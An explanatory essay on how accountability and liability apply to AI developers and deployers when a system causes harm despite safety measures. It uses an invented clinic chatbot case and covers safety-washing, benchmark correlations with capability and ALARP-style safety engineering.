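# Accountability of AI developers and deployers when harm occurs despite safety measures

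## What it means to hold an AI company accountable

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), accountability concerns who has to answer for it when an AI system harms someone. The companies that build and sell these systems add safety measures, such as output filters, user warnings, human reviewers and published safety policies, but people are still harmed. A company can then cite its measures as proof that it took care, and a court, a regulator or the injured person has to work out whether the measures made the system safer or mostly limited the company's responsibility for harm.

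An invented case helps to distinguish these notions. Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. The clinic licenses the underlying model from an AI developer, which trained the model, added a filter that refuses certain requests, such as those for prescription doses, and published a safety policy. The clinic added a disclaimer that the chatbot does not replace a doctor, and a nurse approves each piece of advice before the patient sees it. A patient writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. The chatbot answers that she has probably strained a muscle and should rest. The exchange does not trigger the filter, the nurse approves the answer, and the patient stays at home. She has a blood clot, which travels to her lungs and leaves her with permanent damage.

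The injury alone does not determine who must explain how it happened, who must pay, or who must change something so that the next patient gets better advice. These may be different parties. Perhaps only the developer can find out why the model gave that answer, while the clinic's insurer pays, and the most useful change would be to give the nurse more time for each case.

### Explanation, judgement and consequences

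In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens deliberately kept the definition narrow because "accountability" in political speech often means little more than good behaviour, and nobody can check whether an organisation has accountability in that sense.

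The narrow version is easy to apply to the clinic. The clinic and the developer are both actors. The forum might be a court hearing the patient's claim, or a health inspectorate. The clinic's conduct includes its choice of this model, any testing it did on real symptoms, and the nurse's working conditions. To explain that conduct, the clinic would have to give reasons as well as facts, including why it thought one nurse was enough. The inspectorate could question those reasons, ask for the chatbot's records, and then judge whether the review process was adequate. Possible consequences are damages, a fine, an order to withdraw the chatbot, or bad publicity.

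Scholars have disagreed about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without that possibility an actor is only supplying information. But he chose the milder word "consequences", since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective at getting redress.

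Under this definition, a developer's safety policy starts to matter for accountability only once some body can ask the developer whether it followed the policy, and can act on the answer. Publishing the policy gives such a forum information to use, but a document on a website is addressed to no one in particular, and its readers have no right to question the developer.

Bovens listed five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. An organisation may face several at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens called the problem of "many eyes". The clinic's nurse probably belongs to a profession whose disciplinary body can examine her personal part in the error. The engineers who trained the model had at least as much influence on the advice but may not answer to any comparable body.

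### Cause, blame and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with causation, moral responsibility, blame and liability, yet any one of them can turn up where others are missing.

The simplest sense of responsibility is causation. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article, reprints a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who lost his ship and always held the exceptional winter storms responsible. Storms can be responsible in this sense because they can sink a ship, even though nobody can blame them, sue them or demand their reasons.

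Moral responsibility links a person's voluntary action to an outcome that deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of someone who jumps into the water and saves a drowning person. She is morally responsible for the rescue, but there is nothing to blame her for or hold her liable for. If she stands and watches instead, we may blame her, although she did not cause the drowning. She is still neither liable nor accountable if the law imposes no duty to rescue and no one is in a position to question her.

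Liability, a legal duty to compensate or to pay a penalty, can arise without moral fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on English criminal law, cites the offence of being "found drunk in any highway", which a person commits even if police officers carried him there. Accountability can also arise without fault. A minister may have to explain an official's mistake to parliament, and perhaps resign over it, even if the two have never met.

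The same article separates calling someone to account from finding them at fault. If I drive into your parked car, you may fairly demand an explanation before you know whether I did anything wrong. I may have swerved to avoid a child, in which case the explanation clears me. Similarly, the clinic and the developer can owe the injured patient an account before anyone has shown that either was careless, and a good account might show that both took sensible precautions.

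*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies "liable" to parties who step forward to compensate victims and "accountable" to those who step forward to answer for the harm. A clinic that pays the patient without explaining what happened has dealt only with its liability, and the next patient with a swollen calf may get the same advice.

Three legal terms describe most of the ways a company can come to owe compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In English law, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the injured person must show that the other party owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, she need not show that anyone was careless. Shared fault means that more than one party's carelessness contributed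 to the harm, so they divide the loss. If the injured person was also careless, this is called contributory negligence in English law, and it reduces her compensation.

That reduction has a limit. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how English law is likely to deal with new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement says that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm," in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its examples include a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and warnings. A patient who disregarded the clinic's disclaimer might therefore recover less, but still something, from a clinic that was itself at fault.

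### From developer to user

The clinic case involves the usual parties in an AI supply chain. A developer trains a model, a deployer (here the clinic) puts it to use, and users rely on the result. Real chains are often longer, with one firm supplying data and another building an application on top of the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) starts from the premise that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities for addressing risk. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the clinic knows its patients and can see what happens to them afterwards. "User" is the least precise of the three terms. Both the nurse and the patient use the chatbot, and in other settings, such as a bank scoring loan applications, the person harmed never uses the system.

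Safety measures sit at different points along this chain.

| Kind of measure | How it is supposed to reduce harm | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer shapes the model to refuse dangerous requests and to answer more reliably | The developer's work before the clinic licensed the model |
| Filters | Software blocks certain inputs or outputs | The refusal filter |
| Monitoring | Staff or software look for errors and misuse after release | None, though the clinic could follow up its patients |
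| Human review | A person checks the output before anyone acts on it | The nurse |
| Warnings and terms of use | The company tells users about limits and forbids some uses | The disclaimer |
| Published policies | The company states which risks it will manage, and how | The developer's safety policy |
| Audits | An outsider examines whether the company meets a stated standard | None, though an outside doctor could test the chatbot on past cases |

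Developers combine such measures because each has gaps. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth, with safeguards during training, at deployment and after release so that one failure does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions the usual comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

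The picture only works if the slices cover the same danger. The clinic and its supplier had four visible measures between them, but only the nurse checked whether the advice was medically right. The filter screened for forbidden requests, and the patient's question was an ordinary one. The disclaimer and the policy had no effect on the answer. Counting the measures would therefore overstate the patient's protection.

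Companies have a second reason to adopt some safety measures, which is to protect themselves against legal claims. In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects disputes over AI to depend on evidence and causation, and suggests that record-keeping, disclaimers and human oversight may therefore become important practical safeguards for companies facing claims. Patients often benefit too, since good records help people find and correct errors. But a measure that reduces a company's exposure to consequences more than it reduces the danger works as an accountability shield.

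### Four barriers to accountability

Accountability can fail even when nobody tries to avoid it. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, examined how these barriers apply to machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers.

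When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. This is called the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages and tended to ignore them. Perhaps none of these lapses would have been fatal on its own, but that does not excuse the people involved, many of whom could have acted differently.

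Bovens described four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people in an organisation contributed to a harm. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold every member answerable, or judge each individual by what he or she did. A court that holds a clinic itself liable, for example, need not first decide which employee was at fault. These approaches help less when the people involved work for separate companies, as is now normal in machine learning. According to Cooper and colleagues, firms now build on large pre-trained models from other companies, and many people contributed to those models too. The developer designs for general use while the deployer has one specific use in mind, and harm can arise from the mismatch. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

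Programmers have long treated bugs as an unavoidable part of any large system, which implies that no one is to blame for them. But once a tool exists that catches a certain kind of error, leaving that error in place starts to look careless. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because a statistical model will make some mistakes even when it works as designed. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94% accurate. It would give about 600 wrong results in 10,000 patients, and its makers could describe every one of them as expected. If accuracy dropped after release, they could call the drop a bug, even though the cause may be poor testing or a change in the patients.

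"A computer can never be held accountable," says a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023). People blame computers anyway, partly because the computer is often the nearest cause of the harm and does work that a responsible human used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The 2022 update to Nissenbaum's work adds that people also blame error rates, which can seem more legitimate than blaming the computer. If a cancer detector stays within its 6% margin of error, its makers may treat that margin as a fact about the machine, although people decided that 6% was good enough to release. English law leaves little room for blaming the machine itself. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the task is to identify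 the person or company that should bear responsibility.

Researchers have sometimes declined to use these excuses. Many worked on training methods to reduce unfair treatment of some groups, when they could have blamed it on the nature of statistics. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that professional expectations can weaken both barriers.

Software companies have pressed for strong property rights in their products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some also shift blame to the human user, they write, as Tesla did after accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. Clyde & Co note that the developer of a general model may seek to exclude liability for a deployer's particular use of it and require the deployer to take on responsibility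 instead. The patient had no part in negotiating any such agreement between the developer and the clinic.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Nissenbaum's advice to presume that someone is accountable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows that it was no one's fault, and to keep accountability distinct from the duty to compensate. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms that many hands produce, because otherwise the victims bear the consequences of "bad luck", and because it gives the parties best placed to prevent harm a reason to take extraordinary care. Strict liability would make it easier for the injured patient to obtain compensation, but it would not by itself oblige the developer to explain how it had tested the model.

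## When a safety measure protects the company more than the public

The disclaimer on the clinic's chatbot did not protect the patient with the swollen calf, but it might still help the clinic in court. A safety measure works as an accountability shield when the people who judge the company, such as courts, regulators or customers, can see it, and when it lowers the consequences the company expects to face without proportionately lowering the danger to the public.

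The words "in proportion" are needed because any effective measure lowers the expected consequences for the company. If the clinic halves the number of patients who receive dangerous advice, it will face about half as many claims, but that doesn't make the measure a shield. Suppose instead that the disclaimer prevents 5% of injuries, because a few patients read it and call a doctor, while the clinic's lawyers expect it to cut total compensation by 50%. The disclaimer then reduces the clinic's exposure far more than the danger to patients. Companies rarely have figures like these, so in practice the comparison will be rough.

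A developer gets no credit from outsiders for a safety measure they cannot see. It might remove unreliable medical forums from its training data without telling anyone, which would improve the advice but would not make the developer look more careful. Credit also depends on who is judging. A disclaimer may reassure the clinic's insurer but make no difference to a health inspectorate.

### Effective measures and accountable companies

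Whether a measure works and whether the company still has to answer for harm are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The company remains accountable | The company escapes some accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **The measure reduces the danger** | A clinic sends every patient with a swollen leg straight to a doctor, and still pays if the doctor is careless | A messaging company encrypts messages so that neither outsiders nor the company can read them |
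| **The measure does little** | Air Canada had the correct policy on its website, but its chatbot still misinformed a customer, and the airline was liable | A company publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, and a regulator leaves the company alone |

Of the four examples, the ethics pledge most plainly protects the company rather than the public. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives such a pledge as an example of ethics-washing, though its example does not include the obliging regulator. Air Canada's website did little for the customer and did not protect the airline either. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) cites the case as a precedent for holding companies liable when their AI agents misinform people.

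Encryption protects users against eavesdroppers, but it also benefits the company. Yew and Judge point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that a company unable to read its users' messages saves the cost of answering subpoenas for them and avoids difficult decisions about moderation. If someone uses the service to send threats, encryption does not make the victim any safer, and the company has less to answer for. Any judgment of encryption as a safety measure therefore has to specify the danger being considered.

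### Safety-washing, security theatre and accountability sinks

A related, older term is safety-washing, which means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a company's priority, when it is not. For example, a company might feature its safety team in publicity but give the team little power. Unlike a shield, safety-washing requires a false impression. A disclaimer can work as a shield even when everyone involved knows it does not protect the public, as long as the law gives it effect. Safety-washing can also fail as a shield, or backfire, if customers sue over the false claims.

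Ethics-washing is a broader term because it covers a company's values in general. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses it for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company writes about trust and responsibility on its principles pages, but its release schedules and partnerships determine what it does.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Beyond Security Theater*, describes security theatre as measures that make people feel more secure without making them so, such as photo ID checks in office buildings. He argues in *In Praise of Security Theater* that some theatre can help when people are more frightened than the facts justify, by bringing their fear closer to the real level of risk. A measure that shields a company is different because it reduces the company's exposure rather than the public's fear. Maeda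 and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, apply a similar term to chatbots with humanlike personalities. They suggest that safety work that makes such a personality more agreeable may increase harm by deepening users' attachment to it, while companies shift responsibility onto the users.

An accountability sink is a structure that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. The term comes from the economist Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*. He says a sink has to "break a link" between the people a decision affects and the system that made it. His typical case is a decision that an organisation has delegated to a rule book. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff. When a guest later arrives and no room is ready, the clerk can offer a voucher, but the guest's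 complaint will never reach the executive.

The hotel's staff cuts are a sink because they block complaints, though nobody presented them as a safety measure. A shield can protect a company without blocking complaints. The clinic could read every complaint and still win its cases because of its disclaimer. The review procedure is both a sink and a shield if the clinic answers each complaint by saying that the nurse followed it, and doesn't investigate further. If the nurse then takes the blame, she is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

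None of these terms fits a safety measure that was adopted in good faith and failed. A clinic may choose its safeguards well, test them, and still injure someone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that a safer AI system is one whose errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. This standard helps to recognise good-faith failures, because a clinic that keeps full records and lets patients challenge its advice has opened itself to scrutiny. But it is only a partial test, because a company can keep excellent records and still get more credit than its safeguards deserve.

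### A sincere company and a cynical one

The definition of an accountability shield leaves out motive, so it can apply, uncomfortably, to a measure adopted in good faith. The clinic's managers might sincerely believe that a red warning above each answer will send patients to a doctor, but never test it, and patients might scroll past. The warning is a shield if a court reduces the damages because of it, and only an ineffective safety measure if the court ignores it.

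The managers may be guilty of safety-washing by accident, even if they are honest. Yew and Judge note that calling an argument a pretext can depend on the speaker's motives, while washing can depend simply on whether the rhetoric exaggerates or hides a practice's real effect. The term may seem unfair to honest people, but the injured patient loses the same amount of money whatever the managers believed, and how much to blame them is a separate matter.

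A messaging company might encrypt its service only because it is tired of subpoenas. Its users would get the same protection from eavesdroppers as they would from a company that cared about them. If the encryption reduces the danger of eavesdropping at least as much as it reduces the company's exposure to claims over eavesdropping, it does not count as a shield against those claims. The motive still helps predict what the company will do next, because a company that wants only the legal benefit has no reason to do more than the law rewards and may weaken the protection once the benefit disappears.

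### How technical safeguards influence legal duties

Companies can also use a safeguard to influence which legal duties they have. Yew and Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that people can write computer code to minimise the burden of law. Wu studied file-sharing networks, whose developers tried to get around copyright through design. He distinguished between avoiding existing law, by making it harder to enforce or moving conduct outside it, and changing the law in one's favour, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge see AI companies' protective technologies as serving both purposes.

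Encryption can help a company avoid privacy laws, which generally apply to data that identify people, because the company can argue that encrypted data no longer do. In 2018, Google and Mastercard made a deal to track whether people who saw an online advertisement went on to buy the product in a shop. They matched their records using a cryptographic method that reveals only limited information about the overlap between two datasets. Google said that neither side could view the other's personally identifiable information, but Google still learned more about how its advertising affected shoppers.

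Developers can make similar arguments about synthetic data, which a model generates to replace or supplement real data. Rules on consent may not apply to data that no real person supplied, and copyright may not cover data that no human wrote. Federated learning, which trains a model across many users' devices without collecting their data in one place, raises the same issue. In its 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that such techniques would make it difficult to demonstrate compliance with the requirements for datasets.

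Yew and Judge's main example of change is evaluations, the tests developers use to find dangerous capabilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but too immature to support detailed laws. Commenting on a proposed California law in 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that this combination favours voluntary commitments. The two claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough for a cautious company to act on and still too unsettled to write into a statute.

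Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final text exempts much of it. Some methods of alignment (training models to behave as people intend) use one AI model to check another, which can make it harder to say who is responsible when the check fails.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. Their evidence is mostly company statements and legal arguments, which shows that a safeguard can help a company resist regulation, but not how much it reduced any company's exposure. Google's two requests to the EU had different outcomes, since the final Act contains no explicit exemption for privacy technologies.

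California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that such laws reinforce self-governance, because the developer still sets the thresholds and decides which safeguards are sufficient. A company could then comply fully with its framework while its system remained unsafe in actual use.

### Safety scores that measure capability

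Test scores are among the most visible signs of safety because developers publish them when they release a model. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* whether the standard tests, called benchmarks, measured safety or general ability. They used the term more narrowly than usual, to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capability score of model *i* is its position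 along that combination, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, and reversed rankings have a correlation of −100%. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. The safety benchmarks are scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

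| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
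| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked model capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety. The improvement might be real, since users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, but the larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons. A company that reported only the tests that improve with size would get credit for reducing some dangers while avoiding questions about others that had grown.

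Later work supports the general warning but complicates the details. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability tests than with scores on other tests of the same kind, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Tests with the same label often ranked models differently, especially tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several distinct problems, rather than because the tests are bad.

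Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell from the text. A model might answer "John" out of bias or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ turned out to track reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the link between safety scores and capability depends on which score is used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. One accuracy measure, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

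R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though those models distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues also report that scores on R-Judge and another benchmark seemed negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 models.

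### Why companies may produce too many signs of safety

A general argument suggests that shields will be common even if few companies set out to build them:

1. The people who judge a company cannot observe the risk of its product directly.
2. They therefore rely on visible signs of safety, such as policies, test scores and review procedures.
3. A sign can be cheaper than a reduction in risk.
4. Companies get credit for signs.
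5. So companies produce more signs, and less safety, than they would if outsiders could see the risk.

An inspector cannot tell how likely a chatbot is to make a serious mistake just by looking at it. The developer usually knows more, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to share stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Outsiders can estimate the risk of frequent harms by counting injuries, but this is much harder for rare ones. If a chatbot gave fatal advice once in every 100,000 consultations, a clinic with 5,000 consultations a year would see one such case every twenty years on average, so two years without a death would give an inspector almost no evidence about the chatbot's safety.

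Relying on signs of care does little damage when they match the care actually taken, and they often do. A clinic with a written review procedure is probably more careful than one without. But the benchmark studies found that the match varies, and even an accurate score can mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates look similar, but multiplying the share of requests not refused by how common such requests are in real conversations gives a wider gap. Unrefused requests make up an estimated 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Neither figure reflects how much harm an answer would do. Of the 210 safety benchmarks the paper reviewed, 79% relied mainly or solely on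 pass rates like these. Once a score earns credit, companies also have a reason to improve the score whether or not safety improves.

The argument is most open to challenge on cost. A disclaimer costs far less than more of the nurse's time, but some signs of safety are expensive to fake. A company that lets outsiders attack its safeguards and publishes everything they find will struggle to look good unless the safeguards hold. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a more general version of this point. Suppose companies can prove how good their products are. The best company will do so, to avoid being mistaken for an average one. Buyers then think less of all the companies that stayed silent, so the best of those has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. If this held for AI safety, signs that cost companies little, such as disclaimers,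 would soon lose their value.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) responds that AI companies can attract users with cues of trustworthiness and with flattery, and that users have trouble telling these apart from evidence they could check. The Grossman–Milgrom argument also depends on the audience noticing when information is missing. A regulator that knows which stress tests to expect might well notice, but someone choosing a symptom checker probably would not. Signs of trustworthiness that take little effort to produce are therefore likely to stay effective longest with the public.

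The best evidence that institutions give organizations credit for visible signs of compliance comes from American employment law. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies came to symbolize compliance with discrimination law, and that this influenced how judges understood compliance. In 2015, Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated these policies and procedures as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, without examining whether they worked. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so sympathy for employers is an unlikely explanation.

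Courts can learn to examine safety measures more closely, and in the Air Canada case the airline lost even though its website had the correct information. The employment cases suggest that this learning can take decades, and AI companies keep introducing new kinds of measures for judges to assess. But the comparison is limited because discrimination cases often depend on an employer's reasons, which a judge has to infer from indirect evidence such as policies. A patient with a blood clot can start with a documented injury and the advice that preceded it.

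Even if companies get credit for signs of safety, they still have reasons to reduce risk, because they lose money, customers and staff when accidents happen. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one source of safetywashing, particularly when companies face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but they did not measure how much companies spend on appearances. The incentive to rely on signs of safety should be weakest where victims can easily find out what harmed them and recover their losses, since a company then pays for its accidents however good its policies look.

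## What genuine safety engineering requires

A company that pays for its accidents has a reason to reduce the danger. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have spent decades working out how to do that, and their methods start from a definition of safety that allows for some danger.

### What counts as safe

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A kitchen knife can therefore be safe even though knives cut people every day. The guide advises against using the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because buyers may take it as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example.

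The definition also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. Suppose the clinic's terms restrict its chatbot to minor complaints. Some patients with chest pain will still type their symptoms into it at night, because they are frightened and the rest of the clinic is closed. The clinic has to include these patients in its estimate of the risk.

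Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can establish it by checking components one at a time. *System safety engineering* (2014), a review of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that accidents often come from unintended interactions among components. In the clinic, the software might show the nurse a short summary of each conversation, and the summary for the patient with the swollen calf might leave out the long flight. The summary would be accurate and the nurse's approval reasonable given what she saw, but the patient would still go home with a blood clot.

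Tests of AI often miss problems like this. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most evaluations examine either the underlying model or the finished application from the outside, and overlook what happens between the parts. The clinic can learn something about the model from the developer's test results, but nothing about the summary on the nurse's screen.

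### From hazard to lesson

Safety engineers work in a cycle that starts before they build a system and ends when they retire it. The clinic would begin by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. The chatbot might reassure someone who needs an ambulance or suggest a dangerous dose. The nurse's queue might grow so long that urgent answers arrive late, a hazard that no test of the model would reveal. Staff would enter each hazard in a hazard log, a running list that records who must deal with it.

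The next step is to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Suppose the clinic handles 5,000 consultations a year, ten of them with patients who have a blood clot. If the chatbot wrongly reassures two of those patients and the nurse catches one of the errors, the clinic misses one clot a year, which can be fatal.

That is clearly too many, so the clinic needs better controls. The ISO/IEC guide puts a safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. A safer design tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The clinic could change the design so that anyone who mentions a swollen leg, chest pain or breathlessness goes straight to a doctor, without any assessment by the chatbot. The nurse is a guard, and the disclaimer is information, which under the guide cannot replace a safer design or guards. The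 clinic must also check that the new rule doesn't create another serious risk, such as filling the doctor's day so that other urgent patients wait too long.

The clinic should verify that the rule prevents nine out of ten missed clots before relying on that figure, perhaps by running the software on the records of past patients whose diagnoses are known. It can test the nurse by planting wrong answers among the chatbot's real ones and intercepting any that she approves. If she caught only 12 of 40, the clinic could no longer assume that she stops half of the chatbot's errors and would have to redo its estimate.

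Some risk remains after these measures, in this case about one missed clot every ten years. The clinic has to record this residual risk, and a named person with the authority to spend more money or withdraw the chatbot has to decide whether to accept it. Without such a person, the clinic has accepted the risk by default.

Monitoring then shows whether the estimate holds in real use. The clinic could phone a sample of the patients whom the chatbot told to rest and count how often clot symptoms get past the new rule. Waiting for complaints would not work well, because missed clots are rare and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the clinic. When something does go wrong, staff should look for the reason in the whole system, since telling the nurse to be more careful would leave the faulty summary on her screen. They add what they learn to the hazard log, and repeat much of the cycle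 when the developer updates the model.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British health and safety law, an organisation has generally done enough when it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are in "gross disproportion" to it.

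The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be justified.

Most decisions fall in between. Suppose the clinic values preventing a missed clot at £100,000, averaged over patients who recover and patients who die, and considers three measures in turn.

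| Measure | Cost per year | Missed clots prevented per year | Value of the benefit | Does ALARP require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send patients with clot symptoms straight to a doctor | £10,000 | 0.9 | £90,000 | Yes |
| Phone every other patient with leg pain the next day | £12,000 | 0.05 | £5,000 | Quite possibly |
| Pay a doctor to reread all 5,000 conversations | £250,000 | At most 0.05 | At most £5,000 | No |

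An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the phone calls because they cost more than twice what they are worth. Under ALARP, the clinic has to make them unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a ratio of 2.4 to 1 may not be enough. HSE has no simple formula for this, but when the initial risk is larger, the cost can exceed the benefit by more before it counts as grossly disproportionate. If the calls also saved the clinic money elsewhere, the clinic would have to subtract that saving from the cost, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

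Inspectors rarely need such calculations, because they can usually compare a company's measures with recognised good practice. When a technology is too new to have any, they work from first principles and presume that the company will adopt every further measure it can find, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure does not become compulsory, however, just because a few unusually careful companies have adopted it.

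### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A very short safety case for the clinic might look like this.

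| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The clinic misses no more than one blood clot in ten years |
| Scope | Adult patients, the current version of the model, and no more than 20 reviews an hour for the nurse |
| Argument | The clinic misses a clot only if the software overlooks the symptoms, the chatbot reassures the patient and the nurse approves the answer. All three rarely happen together |
| Evidence | Tests of the software and the chatbot on 200 past clot cases, and of the nurse on 40 planted errors |
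| Remaining doubt | Some patients describe their symptoms in unusual words |

Ten patients a year have a clot, the software misses 10% of them, the chatbot wrongly reassures 20% of those patients, and the nurse approves half of the wrong answers. That gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 missed clots a year.

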